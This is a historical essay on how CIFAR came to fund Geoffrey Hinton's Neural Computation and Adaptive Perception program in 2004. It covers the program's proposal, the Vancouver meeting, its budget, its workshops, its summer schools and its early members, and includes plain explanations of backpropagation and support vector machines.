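# The founding of CIFAR's Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception program, 2004

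## Hinton, CIFAR and the standing of neural networks before 2004

In 2004, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) launched Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception (NCAP), a research program on how brains and machines learn to perceive. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the program and led it for about ten years. It continues as Learning in Machines and Brains. Two of its early members, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Yann LeCun of New York University, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton for helping to develop deep learning, which uses neural networks with several layers between input and output.

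Deep learning now underlies most of artificial intelligence, so people tend to describe the program's founding as a long shot. *Rogue to vogue* (Hemmadi, 2023), a history for the Canadian business publication The Logic, calls it "an unpopular bet that paid out spectacularly". How unpopular the bet was depends on what CIFAR usually backed and how far neural networks had fallen out of favor by 2003.

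### CIFAR and its way of working

John Leyerle, dean of graduate studies at the University of Toronto, began campaigning in 1978 for a Canadian hub of advanced research, according to CIFAR's *Our Story*. The institute opened in 1982. It used the acronym CIAR until 2006, and most documents from the time of the program's founding use that name.

CIFAR picks a question and appoints researchers from different universities and disciplines, whom it calls Fellows, to work on it together for years at a time while keeping their university posts. Canada's granting council for science and engineering, the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC), instead ranks applications from researchers and gives the winners money to run their laboratories. According to ISED (2022), an evaluation by the federal department that partly funds CIFAR, programs run in five-year terms, CIFAR organizes and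 pays for meetings of members and their guests, and members get some money for research and for taking part. People interviewed for the evaluation called CIFAR the only Canadian organization that convenes researchers in this way, but the evaluators warned that many of them helped to run its programs or benefited from them.

In May 2000 CIFAR had a modest annual budget of $10.2 million and a network of 190 researchers, more than 80 of them outside Canada, according to Research Money's *Canadian Institute of Advanced Research enters period of renewal* (2000). The budget was about $54,000 per researcher, before staff costs. Companies, foundations and individuals gave $4.6 million of it, the provinces gave $2.1 million, and Ottawa had just promised $14 million over four years. CIFAR routinely closed programs and opened new ones. Tom Kierans, who chaired the board, told Research Money that once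 a program had broken through to the academic community, "we then look for new frontiers".

A fellowship could still be very valuable to some researchers. Spurgeon's *Institute Calls Canadians Back Home* describes a 36-year-old cosmologist who turned down tenure at Stanford because the young institute offered him a competitive salary, freedom from teaching and administration, and the chance to work with the best people in his field wherever they were.

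### The first program and the move to Toronto

*It's only impossible until it's not*, CIFAR's fortieth-anniversary timeline, dates the institute's first program, Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and Society, to 1983 and traces it to a discussion the year before about combining neuroscience, vision and robotics. According to the timeline, the program's members worked over the next decade mainly on computer vision and on knowledge representation, which is writing down facts in a form that a program can reason with. The timeline also places Hinton in the first cohort of researchers. If that means 1983, it is wrong, because Hinton's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists a post at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh from 1982 to 1987 and dates the CIFAR fellowship from 1987.

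Hinton had several reasons to leave the United States. Onstad (2018) reports in *Mr. Robot*, a Toronto Life profile, that Hinton objected to the Reagan government's interference in Central America, and that he and his wife were about to adopt two children from South America and did not much like the idea of raising them in the US. He also disliked that the Department of Defense paid for most American AI research. His own funding included $394,843 from the Office of Naval Research for 1986 and 1987, held jointly with the psychologist James McClelland. Hinton told Do (2025), in *Reach 2025*, that the fellowship CIFAR offered him was part of the reason he chose Canada.

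Do, writing for CIFAR, adds that the institute "saw a different future as well" when others doubted neural networks. The first program only weakly supports that claim. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn directed it from 1985 to 1994, according to *Dr. Zenon Pylyshyn*, a profile by Rutgers, where he later worked. In 1988 Pylyshyn and the philosopher Jerry Fodor published what became the best-known attack on neural networks as models of the mind, arguing that they could not explain how thoughts are built from reusable parts. So a leading critic of Hinton's approach ran the program that brought him to Toronto. It looks more like a broad AI program with room for a dissenter than one designed to back neural networks. CIFAR did support Hinton, who held its Noranda Fellowship in 1992 when he defended neural networks in Scientific American, according to Sandusky (2024), *Long-time CIFAR Fellow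 Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*.

CIFAR closed the program in 1995. Hinton's fellowship outlived it by three years and ended in 1998, the year he left for London.

### London and back

The Gatsby Foundation, a Sainsbury family charity, had given £10 million for a new research unit at University College London. *Pounds 10m centre to unlock brain's secrets* (Hinde, January 1998) reported that Hinton would head it. The other three recruits were Peter Dayan from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Zhaoping Li from Hong Kong, and Zoubin Ghahramani, who, like Hinton, came from Toronto. The Gatsby Foundation's *Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit* says the original aim was to build biologically realistic and computationally sound models of how the brain computes. When the unit opened, Times Higher Education listed neural networks among the fields the money would support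 over the next ten years.

Hinton stayed for three of those years and returned to his old department in Toronto in October 2001. Neither his curriculum vitae nor a short University of Toronto biography explains why he left or why he came back. The unit had provided long-term money for theorists of learning and regular contact with experimental neuroscientists, giving him a working example of something close to what he would ask CIFAR for.

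### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a program made of simple units joined by connections, each of which carries a number, its weight. A unit multiplies every incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed curve that squashes it into a range such as 0 to 1. In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁, x₂, … and weights w₁, w₂, … has the output

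y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b),

where b is an adjustable offset and f is the squashing curve. A network for reading handwritten digits might take in the brightness of each pixel, pass it through one or more "hidden" layers of units, and finish with ten output units, one per digit. Nobody writes a rule for what makes a 7. Whatever the network can do depends on its weights, and the whole difficulty lies in finding good ones.

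The first celebrated attempt, the perceptron that Frank Rosenblatt built at Cornell in the late 1950s, could adjust only a single layer of weights, and there are simple patterns that no such machine can learn. Hidden layers remove that limit but create a new problem. A training example gives the right answer for the output units and gives no hint of what a hidden unit should have done. Backpropagation, which Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams made famous with a paper in Nature in 1986, solves this by passing blame backwards:

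1. Feed in an example and compute the outputs, layer by layer.
2. Measure the error, for instance as half the squared difference between the outputs and the right answers.
3. For each output unit, calculate how fast the error would change if the unit's summed input changed slightly. Call this number δ.
4. For each hidden unit, take the δ of every unit it feeds, multiply it by the weight of the connection between them, and add up the results. Multiply the total by the slope of the hidden unit's own squashing curve. This gives the hidden unit's δ. Repeat for the layer before, and so on back to the input.
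5. For each weight, multiply the δ of the receiving unit by the signal that came along the connection. The product is the rate at which the error changes with that weight, so move the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error.

The program then does the same for the next example, often many thousands of times over.

### Why researchers preferred other methods around 2000

Backpropagation works in principle for any number of layers, but networks with many layers trained slowly and badly. One reason is in step 4, where the calculation multiplies by the slope of the squashing curve at every layer on the way back. The slope of the standard curve is never more than 1/4, so after five layers the slopes alone have cut the signal to at most 1/1024 of its size. Unless large weights made up the loss, the layers nearest the input barely learned. Most people therefore settled for one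 hidden layer.

Hardware made this worse, since training "took an age on the computers of the era", as Hemmadi puts it. Steve Woods, who studied a rival, search-based kind of AI at the University of Waterloo in the 1990s, told Hemmadi that neural networks "sort of worked" on small jobs such as classifying the corners of images, but that deep learning "just didn't scale". Labelled examples were also scarce, and a large network trained on few examples tends to memorize them and then fail on new ones. According to Onstad, Hinton believed that the idea had been sound all along, but that computers could not yet process the millions of images it needed. He turned out to be largely right, though nobody could check his explanation in 2000.

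Researchers also had a better alternative in the support vector machine, which Vladimir Vapnik and his colleagues at Bell Labs, the American telephone company's research laboratory, had developed in the first half of the 1990s. If two kinds of examples are plotted as two separate clouds of points, many boundaries can divide them. A support vector machine chooses the one with the widest empty margin on either side. Only the points at the edge of the margin, called support vectors, determine the boundary. Where no straight boundary exists, a mathematical function called a kernel lets the method work as if it had moved the points into a space with many more dimensions, where a straight boundary may separate them, without computing their positions there.

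Support vector machines appealed to working scientists because training one means solving a problem with a single best solution, which standard software finds every time, and the theory behind them gives limits on how badly they can do on new examples. Training the same neural network from different random starting weights, by contrast, can give different results, and in 2000 researchers chose layers, units and step sizes more from experience than from theory.

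### How deep the disfavour went

Much of the evidence that neural networks were out of favour comes from people recalling the period after the field had succeeded. Philippe Beaudoin, a master's student around 2000, remembers sitting with about a dozen others while Bengio presented neural networks. "It was kind of rogue AI, almost," he told Hemmadi more than twenty years later. Ilya Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI, told Onstad that Hinton's laboratory in the early 2000s had ten or so students who felt like outsiders, at a time when jobs and funding were scarce. Hugo Larochelle's account of the rejection of his first paper on deep learning is the most quoted. He said a reviewer found the ideas interesting but added, "But it's using neural networks, so no thank you." Larochelle was giving the gist from memory. He was a doctoral student of Bengio's and attended NCAP's summer schools, so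 the rejection came after 2004 and shows only that the prejudice survived CIFAR's decision.

Sources from the time give better evidence. Patrice Simard and two colleagues at Microsoft Research wrote in 2003 that neural networks had fallen out of favour over the previous five years. They said the organizers of NIPS, the field's own main conference, had pointed out in 2000 that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, while papers mentioning support vector machines were more likely to be. Hinton's list of publications fits this. None of the fourteen refereed journal papers he dates between 1998 and 2004 has "neural network" in its title. The words return in 2006. Hinton was working on probability models in those years, which may explain his titles, but a young researcher trying to get papers into NIPS would have chosen similar ones.

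Neural networks were not totally neglected, however. By 1998 a system that LeCun and his colleagues built at Bell Labs, with a neural network at its core, was reading several million bank cheques a day. LeCun's design avoided the training problem by reusing the same small set of weights at every position in the image, which left far fewer weights to learn. On the standard test of handwritten digits, the lead passed between neural networks and support vector machines. LeCun's 1998 network misread about 0.8% of the images, and a support vector machine reduced the figure to 0.56% in 2002. In 2003 Simard's group reported a neural network at 0.4%, in the same paper that described the fall from favour. But most researchers had given up on the idea that such networks would work well beyond a few special tasks.

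Hinton himself had both money and honours. The Royal Society elected him in 1998, and in 2001 he won the Rumelhart Prize, a major award in cognitive science. His basic NSERC grant rose from $36,000 a year in 1987 to $82,500 in 1996 and $121,000 in 2002. He lists about $2.4 million in new awards for 2002 alone, spread over periods of up to seven years: the NSERC grant, $487,714 for computing equipment, and $1.4 million for a Canada Research Chair, a federally funded professorship. Hinton's list also shows grants or contracts in every year from 1982 to 1991, including money from Apple and DuPont specifically for neural networks, although Sandusky writes of scepticism and an "episodic dearth of funding" around the time Hinton came to Canada.

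Hinton's list of grants does support a narrower version of the story. Funders were backing a distinguished scientist, and few of the entries from the mid-1990s onward include a purpose. His chair was in "Machine Learning". A $1.5 million health research grant in 2003, which he shared with several other applicants, was for statistical methods in genomics. Before CIFAR's first payment towards the new program, the last grant he describes as being for neural networks was $9,800 from a firm called Burns Fry Analytics in 1993, for work on financial forecasting.

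## The proposal, its mandate and CIFAR's decision

Hinton's grants in Toronto supported his own laboratory. They did not pay for researchers from different universities and fields, such as psychology and physics, to meet for several days and debate vision. Hinton knew CIFAR well from his years as a Fellow, and according to the institute, he returned in the early 2000s with an idea for a program.

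Hinton has described the next step only briefly, saying in an interview that CIFAR (2025) filmed with him, Bengio and LeCun that he "negotiated with CIFAR" to start the program. That sounds more like a series of conversations than a single pitch.

Sandusky names Bengio and David Fleet among the collaborators who proposed the program with Hinton. Fleet was a computer vision researcher who had also published models of how brain cells compare the images from the two eyes, so he had worked in both of the fields the program was meant to bring together. Sandusky does not give a full list of the proposers, and mentions LeCun only as an early member.

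### How CIFAR chose its programs

Hinton did not have to win an open competition, since CIFAR held its first one about ten years later, according to Research Money's *CIFAR's new strategic vision receives boost with huge response to Global Call*. That call drew 280 responses for two to four places. A panel cut the responses to 12, CIFAR staff interviewed the proposers, and four to six groups were to hold workshops "to see if there's something there to pursue". An international panel would then judge the full proposals. Before that, knowing people at CIFAR, as Hinton did, presumably helped a great deal.

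The formal steps for approving a program are clearer for later years than for 2004. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2017), in an evaluation of CIFAR, described a Research Council of senior academics that advised the president on which programs to approve and renew. The president appointed and chaired this council. The board of directors, drawn from business, the professions and research, made the final decision. A panel of outside researchers reviewed each program before CIFAR renewed it.

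If CIFAR worked the same way in 2004, the council that considered Hinton's proposal answered to Chaviva Hošek, CIFAR's president from 2000 to 2012. Many of the board members who voted on it would have had to take the science on trust. Their risk was limited, though. Hemmadi puts the commitment at $2.5 million over five years, and CIFAR could close the program at the end of that term.

### The meeting in Vancouver

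The only detailed account of CIFAR's decision comes from Mel Silverman, who was in charge of recommending new programs. He told it to the Financial Post for a 2016 article, *How the artificial intelligence revolution was born in a Vancouver hotel*. About 15 researchers, including computer scientists, biologists and experimental engineers, met him at the Metropolitan Hotel in Vancouver, where he listed all their disciplines on a whiteboard. The researchers wanted to teach a machine to learn as a child does, and they expected to also find out something about human learning.

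Silverman was a physician, and he said physicians tend to question authority. According to the article, a computer scientist in his position would probably have thanked the group and moved on, because most computer scientists thought the idea was nuts. Silverman noticed that the others went quiet and listened when Hinton spoke. He also liked the size of the problem and the group's willingness to keep working on it at some risk to their careers. One of them told him "we're kind of weird" and said that if CIFAR wanted a high-risk, adventurous group, this was it. Silverman thought that sounded cool and persuaded CIFAR to fund them.

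Silverman judged the people and the question rather than whether neural networks would work, which is sensible for someone who cannot judge the method. His most specific evidence was how the people in the hotel meeting room treated Hinton, which fits poorly with his remark about questioning authority. Their silence is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they had come to support a program that Hinton would lead, and researchers who thought he was wrong had little reason to be there. CIFAR had better evidence of Hinton's standing in his election to the Royal Society and his Rumelhart Prize, which did not depend on his friends in the group.

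The line about being weird was also a good pitch, even if it was sincere. CIFAR's chairman had talked of looking for new frontiers, and a group that called itself weird and adventurous fit that aim. Being out of fashion hurt a paper's chances at NIPS, but it could help a proposal at CIFAR.

Silverman was speaking about 12 years after the event, when the world's biggest technology companies were spending billions of dollars on neural networks. People who backed a success tend to remember having had good reasons and some courage. Most of his account is plausible, and the reasons he gave are modest. He did not say that he foresaw deep learning. But the account is one man's memory of the meeting, and it cannot show what the Research Council or the board thought. It also leaves the order of events uncertain. In CIFAR's later competition, the workshop came before the full proposal. The Vancouver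 meeting may have served the same purpose, or Silverman may already have had a written proposal.

### Dating the decision

The Financial Post article put the meeting in 2004, 12 years before 2016, but according to CIFAR, Hinton was already leading the program by early 2004. If both are roughly right, the meeting took place in late 2003 or the first weeks of 2004.

The meeting may well have taken place in December 2003, but this is a guess. NIPS met in Vancouver from 8 to 13 December that year, according to its general chair, Sebastian Thrun, in *Call for Papers*, so many of the people Hinton wanted would have been in the city anyway. A writer in 2016 could also fairly call December 2003 "12 years ago". But NIPS met in Vancouver every December in those years, and neither Silverman's account nor CIFAR's connects the meeting with the conference. A December meeting would also have left CIFAR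 only a few weeks to approve the program if Hinton really was leading it by early 2004.

The year of the launch is much firmer. Sandusky and Hemmadi both give 2004, as do Farrow (2019), in *Turing Award honours CIFAR's 'pioneers of AI'*, and Brain Canada's *Creating computers that work like the human brain*. All four accounts may rely on CIFAR's own records, so they may not be independent evidence. More independent evidence comes from LeCun, who in January 2012 posted an exchange between Hinton and the Toronto statistician Radford Neal during a talk that Neal gave at a CIFAR workshop in 2004. LeCun posted it as a joke, months before the image-recognition contest that made deep learning famous, so he had no founding story to protect. He did not say where the workshop took place. It could have been an early meeting of the new program or even the Vancouver meeting.

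Some accounts date the program's start to 2003 rather than 2004. Hinton and his collaborators were probably already talking to CIFAR by then, and a writer could reasonably count from those talks. The earlier date may also come from a miscount. Sandusky says that Hinton led the program for ten years, and CIFAR's *Geoffrey Hinton* lists him as director from 2004 until 2013. That is ten calendar years if both 2004 and 2013 are included, but subtracting ten from 2013 gives 2003.

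The program began in 2004, although its renewal dates can also seem to point to 2003. CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains*, the program's current web page, puts the first renewal in 2008, five years after 2003, but the next renewal came in 2014, six years later. These dates fit five-year terms if the first ran from 2004 to 2009, CIFAR decided on the renewal a year early, and the second ended in 2014. At best, 2003 is the date of the discussions that led to the program.

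### What the program set out to do

The proposal's objective, as quoted by Sandusky, was for members to use insights from many disciplines to "fully realize how the brain learns and interprets visual information", and then to use those insights to build machines "capable of learning in ways similar to humans".

"Neural computation" in the program's name refers to the study of the brain as something that calculates, including what a network of simple cells works out and how. The term suits both biologists who record from cells and computer scientists who simulate them. Scientists had used it for years, and a leading journal had been called Neural Computation since 1989, so the program's founders need not have chosen it to avoid the words "neural network", which reviewers disliked.

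"Adaptive perception" means perception that improves with experience. Seeing feels effortless, which hides how much the brain has to add to what reaches the eye. Take the simple matter of telling white from grey. The light that reaches the eye from a surface is

L = E × R,

where E is the light falling on the surface and R is the fraction that the surface reflects. A sheet of white paper that reflects 80% of the light, in a dim corner that gets 50 units, sends the eye 40 units. A grey card that reflects 40%, beside a window that gets 100 units, also sends 40. The eye receives only L, and there is no way to recover two unknown numbers from one. Yet people usually see the paper as white and the card as grey. They use the surroundings, together with assumptions about how light and surfaces normally behave, and when an assumption is wrong they see an illusion.

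CIFAR's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2007) includes a tutorial on this problem by Yair Weiss, covering lightness perception and illusions. Many people in computer vision tried to write the assumptions down by hand, but Hinton's group wanted machines to learn them from images.

### Why vision

The objective mentions only one sense, vision. It gives no reason for this choice, but vision was the obvious place to test ideas about brains and machines together. Neuroscientists knew more about the visual cortex than about most other parts of the cortex. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found cells in a cat's brain that respond to an edge at one angle and hardly at all to edges at other angles. Computer scientists had plenty of images and could count a program's mistakes, as they already did with handwritten digits.

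In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field had a program search small patches of nature photographs for a set of basic patterns that could rebuild any patch by adding up just a few of them. They gave the program no information about edges or brains, but the patterns it found were mostly short edges at various angles and positions, much like those that Hubel and Wiesel's cells responded to most strongly. This did not prove that the brain uses the same procedure, since different procedures can produce the same patterns. But it gave neuroscientists a possible reason for what they had found, and it gave engineers some hope that a machine could discover useful features without labels. At the 2007 summer school, Olshausen taught what scientists know and don't know about biological vision.

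The need for labels was one of the main reasons to look to the brain. A child learns to see without anyone naming everything it sees. Hinton gave a numerical version of this argument in a public question-and-answer session in 2014. The brain has about 10¹⁴ connections, he said, and a person lives for about 10⁹ seconds. If each connection has a strength to set, a person must set about 100,000 strengths per second. No parent or teacher supplies corrections at close to that rate, so Hinton concluded that most of the information must come from sensory input. The argument's weak point is its assumption that learning has to set most of the strengths, since evolution may build in much of the structure and many connections may not need precise values. Still, the argument explains why someone who cared about brains would want machines to learn from unlabelled images, at a time when most successful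 systems learned from labelled ones.

### How the two aims fit together

Read literally, the objective was to work out how the brain learns, then build machines that learn in a similar way. According to CIFAR's current web page for the program, members use neuroscience and cognitive science to understand learning in machines, and also use machine learning to understand brains.

Backpropagation shows why the second direction is useful. The method sends error signals back through the same connections, using the same weights, but real nerve connections mostly carry signals one way. A brain using standard backpropagation would apparently need a second set of connections for the return signals, with strengths that somehow matched those of the first. Critics took this as a reason to think that backpropagation had nothing to do with brains. Others saw a question for biologists, which was how the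 brain decides which connections to change if it doesn't use backpropagation. That question would be hard to state so exactly without the machine method. CIFAR still lists "credit assignment mechanisms", the technical name for this problem, among the program's research topics.

The two-way exchange seems to have been part of the program from early on. At the 2007 summer school, Hinton lectured on an efficient way to train networks that can generate data, and Bengio on "Deep Architectures for Baby AI". Hugh Wilson lectured on binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different picture and the viewer's perception alternates between them. That subject is of little direct use for building a better digit reader, but it makes sense in a program also meant to explain how people see.

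### What the objective leaves out

The objective does not promise a product, a company or any benefit to the Canadian economy. It doesn't mention speech or language either, although in a later description of the program Brain Canada looked forward to computers that understand the meaning of language. The terms "neural network" and "deep learning" do not appear, whereas Farrow, writing after the Turing Award, described the program as being about the three winners' shared interest in neural networks. The objective also doesn't mention making AI safe or its effects on society, but according to Sandusky, the program's members have since expanded their work to ethical questions, including privacy, accountability and transparency.

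CIFAR quoted the objective twenty years later in an article celebrating Hinton's Nobel Prize. The quotation is only a statement of aims, so these gaps are weak evidence of what the full proposal left out. It may have discussed applications at length, as proposals to funders often do. The published words do show that CIFAR agreed to support a scientific question about brains and machines, approached through vision. The first half of the objective is still unmet, because nobody yet fully understands how the brain learns to see.

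## The budget and what it paid for

Published figures for what CIFAR spent on NCAP differ widely. Hemmadi's figure of $2.5 million over five years averages $500,000 a year. The newspaper article that included Silverman's memories of the Vancouver meeting gave a total of about $10 million over ten years, or $1 million a year. *Three Pioneers in Artificial Intelligence Win Turing Award* (The New York Times, 2019) reports that Hinton created the program in 2004 with "less than $400,000" from CIFAR, but does not give the period this sum covered.

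The best evidence for the budget is Hinton's own curriculum vitae, dated June 2015. It lists $10,000 he received from CIFAR in 2003 to develop a proposal, $2.5 million in 2004 for a five-year program, and another $2.5 million in 2009 to renew it for five years. The 2004 entry describes a program "that I will direct", so he almost certainly wrote it at the time, which makes it a better record than an interview given after deep learning had succeeded. The amounts are presumably in Canadian dollars, since he marked many of his American grants "(US)" and left the Canadian ones unmarked.

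In the same document, Hinton lists a CIFAR workshop on "Neural Computation" in Vancouver in December 2003, the year CIFAR paid him to develop a proposal. This is very probably the Vancouver meeting that Silverman remembered.

The 2009 entry records a renewal for $2.5 million, the same amount as the first grant and worth slightly less after five years of inflation. The two grants therefore total $5 million over ten years. To reach $10 million, the second grant would have had to be $7.5 million, three times the first, which would not have been unreasonable for a field that was starting to succeed. The higher figure may include staff and other costs that CIFAR did not count in the grants, or someone may have doubled the total by mistake, but both explanations are guesses.

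The New York Times figure is probably the first year's budget converted into US dollars. A Canadian dollar was worth about 77 US cents on average in 2004, so one year's C$500,000 came to about US$385,000. The article doesn't confirm this, but the amounts are close. Taking the figure as the budget for the whole first term would understate that budget by a factor of five.

Even at the correct figure, NCAP was a small expense for CIFAR. According to Industry Canada's *Evaluation of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research* (2013), a federal grant of $25 million made up about a third of the institute's revenue over the five years to 2012. That implies total revenue of about $15 million a year, of which NCAP's grant was roughly 3%. The federal government did not direct its money to particular programs, so its grant can't be used to check NCAP's budget.

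### What the money could buy

If 15 people, about the number who met Silverman in Vancouver, had shared $500,000 a year equally, each would have had about $33,000. The actual shares were probably smaller, because the program also had to pay for meetings. For comparison, Hinton lists $50,000 from an American company to support one postdoctoral researcher for part of 2008.

Later descriptions of CIFAR suggest how it would have divided the money. CIFAR covers travel costs and gives each Fellow a stipend (Mann, 2019, *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams*). According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, it also typically pays for two or three meetings a year per program, and has extra money for members' risky joint projects.

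Suppose, using invented but reasonable numbers, that NCAP held two workshops and a summer school each year, with 25 people at each, and spent $2,000 per person on flights, hotels and food. That would have come to $150,000, leaving about $23,000 of the budget for each of 15 members. A professor could support a doctoral student for about a year with that, or perhaps pay the university to find someone else to teach a course. It would not have gone far towards a laboratory or a large computer.

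Hinton's other grants make the scale clearer:

| Funder and year of award | Purpose | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR, 2004 | The whole NCAP program | $500,000 |
| Canada Research Chair, 2002 | Hinton's professorship | $200,000 |
| NSERC, 2002 | Hinton's research | $121,000 |
| Canada Foundation for Innovation and Ontario Innovation Trust, 2002 | Computing equipment and software | about $122,000 |
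| Gatsby Foundation, 1998 | The London unit | £1 million |

Hinton's three awards from 2002 totaled about $443,000 a year, nearly as much as CIFAR gave the entire network. The computing equipment alone cost almost as much over four years as NCAP received in one year. The Gatsby money was worth more than C$2 million a year at 2004 exchange rates, over four times CIFAR's funding, though it had to support a research unit with its own staff.

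So when NCAP members trained networks, they must have relied mainly on students and machines that other funders paid for. This makes it hard to say how much of their success was due to CIFAR. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada had the same problem across the institute, because most projects had several funders and researchers often got their results in their main work, which CIFAR did not fund. CIFAR's contribution was mostly to bring people from different cities and fields together in person, repeatedly, for years.

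### The workshops

Hinton lists 11 CIFAR workshops that he organized or helped organize from 2004 to 2008. Seven of them took place in Vancouver in December, when NIPS met there. Many members would have flown in for the conference anyway, so CIFAR could save on air fares. When NIPS was held in Granada, Spain, in December 2011, the CIFAR workshop was held there too.

The topics followed the mandate closely. Members met to discuss object recognition, the perception of human motion, the perception of wholes and parts, and how the cortex learns. Two workshops, in December 2005 and April 2006, were on energy-based learning, a family of methods in which a network learns to give low scores, or "energies", to plausible combinations of data and high scores to implausible ones. Another, in April 2008, was on inhibitory interneurons (brain cells that quieten other cells), a topic far from any commercial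 product. Hinton organized a workshop on using graphics chips for machine learning in May 2011, and the first CIFAR workshop in his list with "deep learning" in its title was in December of that year.

Mann says that members at CIFAR meetings show each other unpublished or unfinished work and ask for criticism. If NCAP's early workshops worked this way, they gave members expert criticism from people who did not object to neural networks in principle, which members could not count on from NIPS reviewers. Such a group risks agreeing too easily, but the presence of biologists and psychologists would have helped with that, at least when someone made a claim about the brain.

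### The summer schools

NCAP held its first five-day summer school in Toronto in July 2005 and repeated it every summer. Sandusky traces the idea to the Connectionist Models Summer School, which Hinton had led in San Diego. ("Connectionist" was the usual word in the 1980s for neural network research.) According to his own list, Hinton helped organize that school three times, in Pittsburgh in 1986 and 1988 and in San Diego in 1990.

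Accounts of the size of the early schools differ. Sandusky counts 28 participants in 2005, whom the program chose by competition. Hemmadi, who interviewed two former participants, describes about 15 people in a small conference room in Toronto's computer science department. The surviving school programs support a number closer to Sandusky's, since they list 17 students who gave talks in 2006 and 21 people who gave short talks in 2007, not counting the teachers. The smaller number may be right for some sessions, or the participants may have misremembered it after twenty years.

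Professors gave tutorials and students presented their own research. Ruslan Salakhutdinov told Hemmadi that there were also afternoon coding sessions. Salakhutdinov had been working at a Toronto bank when he ran into Hinton on the street in 2005 and went back to do a doctorate with him.

Hinton began his lectures at the first school with mixtures of Gaussians, a standard statistical way of describing data as several overlapping clusters (CIAR, 2005). He then gave two lectures on other probability models and finished with deep belief nets, many-layered networks that he and his colleagues had found a way to train one layer at a time. The reading for that last lecture was a paper they had submitted to *Neural Computation*, which published it in 2006. Students could learn the method from one of its inventors before the paper came out.

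CIAR's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2006) lists five teachers, each with a day of lectures. Hinton taught methods for learning layers of features, and LeCun taught energy-based learning for vision. Sam Roweis covered probabilistic models, Kevin Murphy covered learning the structure of such models from data, and Yair Weiss lectured on perception and illusions. One of LeCun's two lectures was called "Deep Learning for Generic Object Recognition", so members were already using the term five years before it appeared in the title of a workshop.

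Salakhutdinov spoke that year about using neural networks to compress data, about three weeks after Science published his paper with Hinton on the subject. The other student speakers included Hugo Larochelle, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and Roland Memisevic. Not everyone worked on neural networks or on vision in the narrow sense. Scott Leishman, for example, presented a way to read scanned text by treating it as a secret code to break.

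The teachers in 2007 were Hinton, Bengio, Weiss, Bruno Olshausen and Hugh Wilson, and the last three lectured on how people or animals see. CIFAR's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2007) also lists 21 shorter talks, but only about three have titles that are clearly about brains or human vision, including one by Nicolas Heess on the visual cortex of macaques. Ilya Sutskever talked about modelling sequences, Raia Hadsell about robots that learn to find their way off-road, and Sumit Chopra about house prices. The program was teaching biology to a group of mostly young machine-learning researchers. That may have been the intention, but it also suggests that the machine half of the mandate was attracting more students than the brain half.

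Larochelle told Hemmadi that he met many people at the summer school who now have "tremendous careers in AI", and that the network was very useful to him as a junior researcher. A journalist writing about the success of Canadian AI naturally talks to people who did well, so Larochelle's account can't show what the average student gained. But the benefit is easy to believe, because in 2006 he could spend a week with Hinton and LeCun and present his own work. Holding the school in a university room for five days was also cheap. It now has more than 2,700 alumni, according to Sandusky, and is called the Deep Learning + Reinforcement Learning Summer School.

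### Renewals and new directors

Hinton lists the money for the 2008 renewal under 2009, which supports the idea that CIFAR made the decision about a year early. The second renewal came in 2014.

The exact year Hinton stopped being director is unclear. CIFAR's profile of him gives 2013, but his curriculum vitae lists his fellowship until 2014, so he may have given up the directorship first. Either year is plausible, since he began working half-time for Google in March 2013 and became an emeritus professor in July 2014. Bengio and LeCun took over as co-directors. CIFAR had renamed the program Learning in Machines & Brains by March 2017, when federal evaluators used the new name in their report.

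By the end of Hinton's time as director, these researchers no longer had trouble raising $500,000 a year. In 2013 Google gave Hinton a two-year, $1 million grant, which he shared with Bengio, LeCun, Salakhutdinov and Richard Zemel, another early member. The five of them received as much per year from that grant as CIFAR had been giving the whole program. In 2017 the federal government promised CIFAR $125 million for a national AI strategy, 50 times NCAP's first five-year grant.

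CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains* lists two more renewals, in 2019 and 2025. The program's co-directors are now Konrad Kording of the University of Pennsylvania and Timothy Lillicrap of Google DeepMind. Bengio chairs its advisory committee. Larochelle, who attended the early summer schools as a student, is a member.

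## The first members and their early research

CIFAR's later accounts name many famous researchers as early members of NCAP without giving the years they joined. Sandusky, for example, lists Andrew Ng, Sebastian Seung, Max Welling and Ruslan Salakhutdinov as "early" members alongside Bengio and LeCun. CVs and other dated documents suggest that the founding group was smaller.

### Who belonged at the start

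Hinton became a CIFAR Fellow again in 2004. Yair Weiss, a vision researcher at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, has the next best-documented start date. His curriculum vitae from about 2008, before deep learning was famous, dates his fellowship in the program from December 2004, but VideoLectures' *Yair Weiss* gives 2005. Bengio's curriculum vitae also gives 2004, while NEXT Canada's *Yoshua Bengio* gives 2005. Fleet lists his own fellowship from 2005, although he had helped to propose the program.

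CIFAR may have made its first appointments around December 2004, when Hinton held a workshop on object recognition in Vancouver, and some members may have counted their membership from the first full year. If so, Fleet was also a founding member.

The evidence that LeCun was one of the first members comes from later accounts. Farrow writes that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun "came together at CIFAR in 2004", and the University of Toronto's *A.M. Turing Award, the 'Nobel Prize of computing,' given to Hinton*, also from 2019, says that the new program included all three. LeCun was very probably involved by December 2005, when the program held a workshop on his specialty, energy-based learning.

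The other names are less certain. Sandusky lists Richard Zemel, Brendan Frey and Nando de Freitas as Canadian members but gives no dates for them. A University of Toronto profile dates Frey's CIFAR fellowship to 2006 but doesn't name the program. Frey also worked on genes, so the fellowship may have been in CIFAR's separate program on that subject. Zemel and Frey had both done doctorates with Hinton in the 1990s, and Welling published a paper with Hinton and Zemel in 2004. They belonged to Hinton's circle by then, whether or not CIFAR had appointed them. Ng had written a paper with Weiss, but neither that paper nor Sandusky's list shows when Ng or Seung became a member. Terrence Sejnowski, who invented the Boltzmann machine with Hinton and David Ackley in the 1980s, isn't on her list.

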